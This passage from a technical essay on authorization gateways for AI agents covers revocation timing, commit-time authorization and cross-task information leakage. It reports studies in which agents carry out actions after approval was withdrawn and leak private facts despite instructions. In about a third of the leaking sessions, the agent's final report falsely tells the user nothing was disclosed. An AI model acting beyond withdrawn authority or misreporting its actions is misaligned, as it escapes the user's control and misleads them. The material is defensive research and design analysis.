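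Sequences of calls cause more trouble than single calls. Suppose a policy lets an agent make payments of up to $500 without asking. The gateway would allow each of ten $490 payments, which total $4,900.

Different permissions can also combine harmfully, as when an agent reads under one task's grant and writes under another's. Hartman describes an attacker who takes control of two agents, one allowed to read a customer list and the other allowed to send messages outside the company. Each token is as narrow as it should be, and no single request breaks a rule. Hartman proposes a monitor that looks for suspicious patterns across agents, along with decoy credentials that no legitimate task would use. He admits that the monitor must learn what is normal in each new installation before it can recognise unusual behaviour.

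Some of this belongs in the grant itself, which can name individual fields and cap the total amount of money as well as the number of calls. A gateway can also record where data came from and check whether it may go to its destination. This works best for exact copies, because the gateway may not recognise a customer's details if the agent rewrites them in its own words.

For the remaining cases, the gateway can ask the user, but the user's answers become less reliable as the number of questions grows. Hartman suggests limiting how many approval requests an agent can send, forcing a pause after a run of approvals, and sometimes presenting a harmless request as suspicious to see whether the approver is paying attention. He doesn't claim that these measures solve the problem.

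### Services honour scopes, logout and revocation

When the gateway logs out at the end of Monday's task, it relies on the payroll site to end the login session. Some sites leave the session open and only tell the browser to delete its cookie.

This failure does limited harm when the gateway injects the credential, because the assistant is locked out whatever the site does. The open session is still a risk if a copy of the cookie exists elsewhere, perhaps in a log or with someone who broke into the gateway.

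The failure is more serious when the agent holds the token itself. Hartman explains that services remember earlier authorization decisions and sometimes lose contact with the system that issues revocations, so nobody can guarantee that a revocation takes effect everywhere at once. If a service takes time d to act on a revocation and the token has time r left before it expires, the token stays usable for

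min(d, r)

If a service updates its records every ten minutes, a revoked token with eight hours left could work for ten more minutes, while one with a minute left works for at most that minute. If the revocation never reaches the service, the eight-hour token works for all eight hours. Hartman therefore treats very short lifetimes as the main control and recommends the proxy for services that handle revocation badly.

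Scopes depend on the service in the same way, since a fault in its code could let a read-only token make changes.

This is one of the easier assumptions to test. Using a test account, a company can try to write with a read-only token, or log out and resend the old cookie. It should repeat these tests from time to time because services change. Manual revocations need the same check. LiteLLM's team had flagged its master key for revocation in May, and trying the key once afterwards would have shown that it still worked.

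### Ending a session ends its effects

Closing a session stops new requests, but actions the agent has already started may continue. Suppose Monday's grant also allowed the assistant to schedule a back payment for Friday. The assistant schedules it at 10:05, and the session closes at 10:10. On Wednesday the user discovers a mistake and withdraws the approval. If the payroll site checked the approval only on Monday, it will still pay on Friday.

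Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization for such cases. At the moment when a service makes a change permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that change. A justification consists of:

- an approval that nobody has withdrawn
- the facts on which the approval depended, such as the version of a document, which must still hold
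- any earlier steps that had to finish first
- a match between the approved change and the one about to happen
- permission to use this path, for instance because nobody has cancelled the branch of work that led to it.

All five must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with a support ticket. Approval 3 covers the ticket at version 7. Somebody edits the ticket, which becomes version 8, and its owner gives approval 4 for the new version and later withdraws it. Nobody has withdrawn approval 3. If a service asks separately whether some approval is live and whether some approval names the current version, approval 3 satisfies one check and approval 4 the other. Yet nobody now approves a change to version 8. In symbols, the faulty service tests

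∀ check ∃ justification that passes it

where the rule requires

∃ justification ∀ checks, it passes them.

A service must check the approval and write the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the owner could withdraw the approval between the check and the write. When one system keeps the approvals and another makes the change, the approval system issues a single-use reservation that soon expires, and the other system uses it up as part of the write.

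Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws since fixed, to show that the problem is real. In twelve, an approval did not cover what the agent then did, although nothing had changed in between. In the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten.

Santos-Grueiro then tested five models on tasks whose instructions stated the authorization rule. When the models weren't told that authority had changed, all five usually finished the task with unauthorized effects, even where they could have discovered the change by checking. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these effects with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer with the open models Qwen and Gemma.

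Enforcement at the service did not vary in this way. In one test, coding agents fixed a bug and tried to publish the fix to production after somebody had withdrawn the approval to do so. A service that checked only the state of the code accepted all twelve releases, and the code had passed its tests. A service that also checked the approval accepted none. After eleven of the twelve refusals, the agents published to a staging site, which the instructions named as a fallback and for which they had a separate approval. The check typically added less than a millisecond to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

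The method works only if the service that makes the change permanent cooperates. It also relies on the systems that issue approvals being trustworthy, and it protects only against changes in facts that the policy lists. A company can't add such a check to a payroll site run by someone else, but its gateway could hold the payment due on Friday until that day and recheck the approval before sending it.

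The gateway shouldn't cancel everything a user approved during a session when that session ends. A user who schedules a payment for Friday wants it to happen after the task is over, so the approval for that payment needs its own end date.

Commit-time authorization does not affect changes that are already permanent, such as a forwarding rule, a webhook or an approved outside application, some of which keep working for years. The gateway can record each one as the agent creates it and list them for the user at the end of the task. The list should be empty for Monday's task, so any entry would be a reason to look more closely.

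### Separate authority is enough

Even with perfect separation of authority, an agent can carry information from one task to the next in its context. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, tested whether this information affects what agents do on other websites. Each test has two steps in one continuous session:

1. The user tells the agent not to reveal their other accounts or personal details to any website. The agent then does a job on one site that requires it to read a private fact. For example, it looks up the user's role in a trade union's list of members.
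2. The user asks for something on a second site, such as registration for a community event. The page offers registration through several organisations, including the union, alongside "Continue without an organization".

Every option completes the registration equally well, and the general one reveals nothing. If the agent picks the union option, the event site's access log records that choice, and the operator can infer the union membership. The site contains no hostile text and no question about union membership. The browser's protections all work, so the site can't read the union's pages or cookies.

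For the general case, let S be the private fact, O the action that the second site observes, and V everything else the site knows about the visit. Information leaks if, for some action o and two possible facts s and s′,

Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v)

that is, if the agent's choice depends on the private fact. A single matching choice doesn't prove this, because an agent might always pick the first option. Shahriar and colleagues therefore changed which fact the agent learned from run to run, and also ran the second step with agents that had learned nothing.

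The benchmark has 20 kinds of private fact and 100 tasks, and the researchers ran 9,760 sessions with six models. Agents that carried a private fact took the matching action in 61.1% of sessions. The rate was 90.3% for organisational affiliations such as the union. In 18.1% of sessions the agent had written in its own memory that it must not share the fact, and in 56.7% of those sessions it revealed the fact anyway. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final report assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

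Some matches would have occurred by chance. On a page with three specific options and one general one, an agent that chose at random would match a quarter of the time. The researchers also built the pages to offer an option for each possible fact, and an ordinary website may give an agent fewer chances to reveal something. The rates therefore show that an explicit instruction was often not enough to prevent leaks, but they don't predict how often agents leak on the open web.

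A session-tracking gateway would have allowed all of this, because the grant for the second task covers registration for the event, which includes registering through the union. C(t) ⊆ G(t) holds throughout, and the agent can make the revealing choice without a credential from the union's site. If the user had asked for both things in one request, even a perfect label would have put them in the same task.

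When the tasks are separate, the remedy is to start the second one in a new conversation, without notes from the first, so that the agent doesn't have the fact and can't act on it. The user may then have to repeat some details, and the remedy fails if the software saves the fact to long-term memory. When one task needs both sites, the software could give the second step to a sub-agent that receives only the details needed for registration. Somebody still has to decide which details those are, and if the main agent decides, it may include the fact.

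### Assumptions, failures and mitigations

| Assumption | What fails if it is false | What reduces the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway is intact | An attacker can use or copy every user's credentials and rewrite session records | Decryption keys in separate hardware, a delay before new versions, an audit log in another system |
| Every request passes through it | The agent acts outside every grant, and the gateway has no record of it | Network rules outside the agent's machine, replacement of old credentials, comparison with the services' logs |
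| Somebody labels each task correctly | A request gets another task's authority | Labels from the user or the software, with the model able only to narrow them |
| The policy matches what the user meant | The gateway allows unwanted calls, or harmful combinations of permitted ones | Limits on fields, totals and counts, checks on where data goes, a few specific questions to the user |
| Services honour scopes, logout and revocation | Copied or revoked credentials keep working, and narrow tokens allow too much | Credential injection, short lifetimes, regular tests with old credentials |
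| Ending a session ends its effects | Scheduled actions run after somebody withdraws approval, and new rules or applications keep their access | A check when the change becomes permanent, and a list of lasting changes at the end of each task |
| Separate authority is enough | Private facts from one task influence the agent's choices in another | A new conversation for each task, and sub-agents that receive only what they need |
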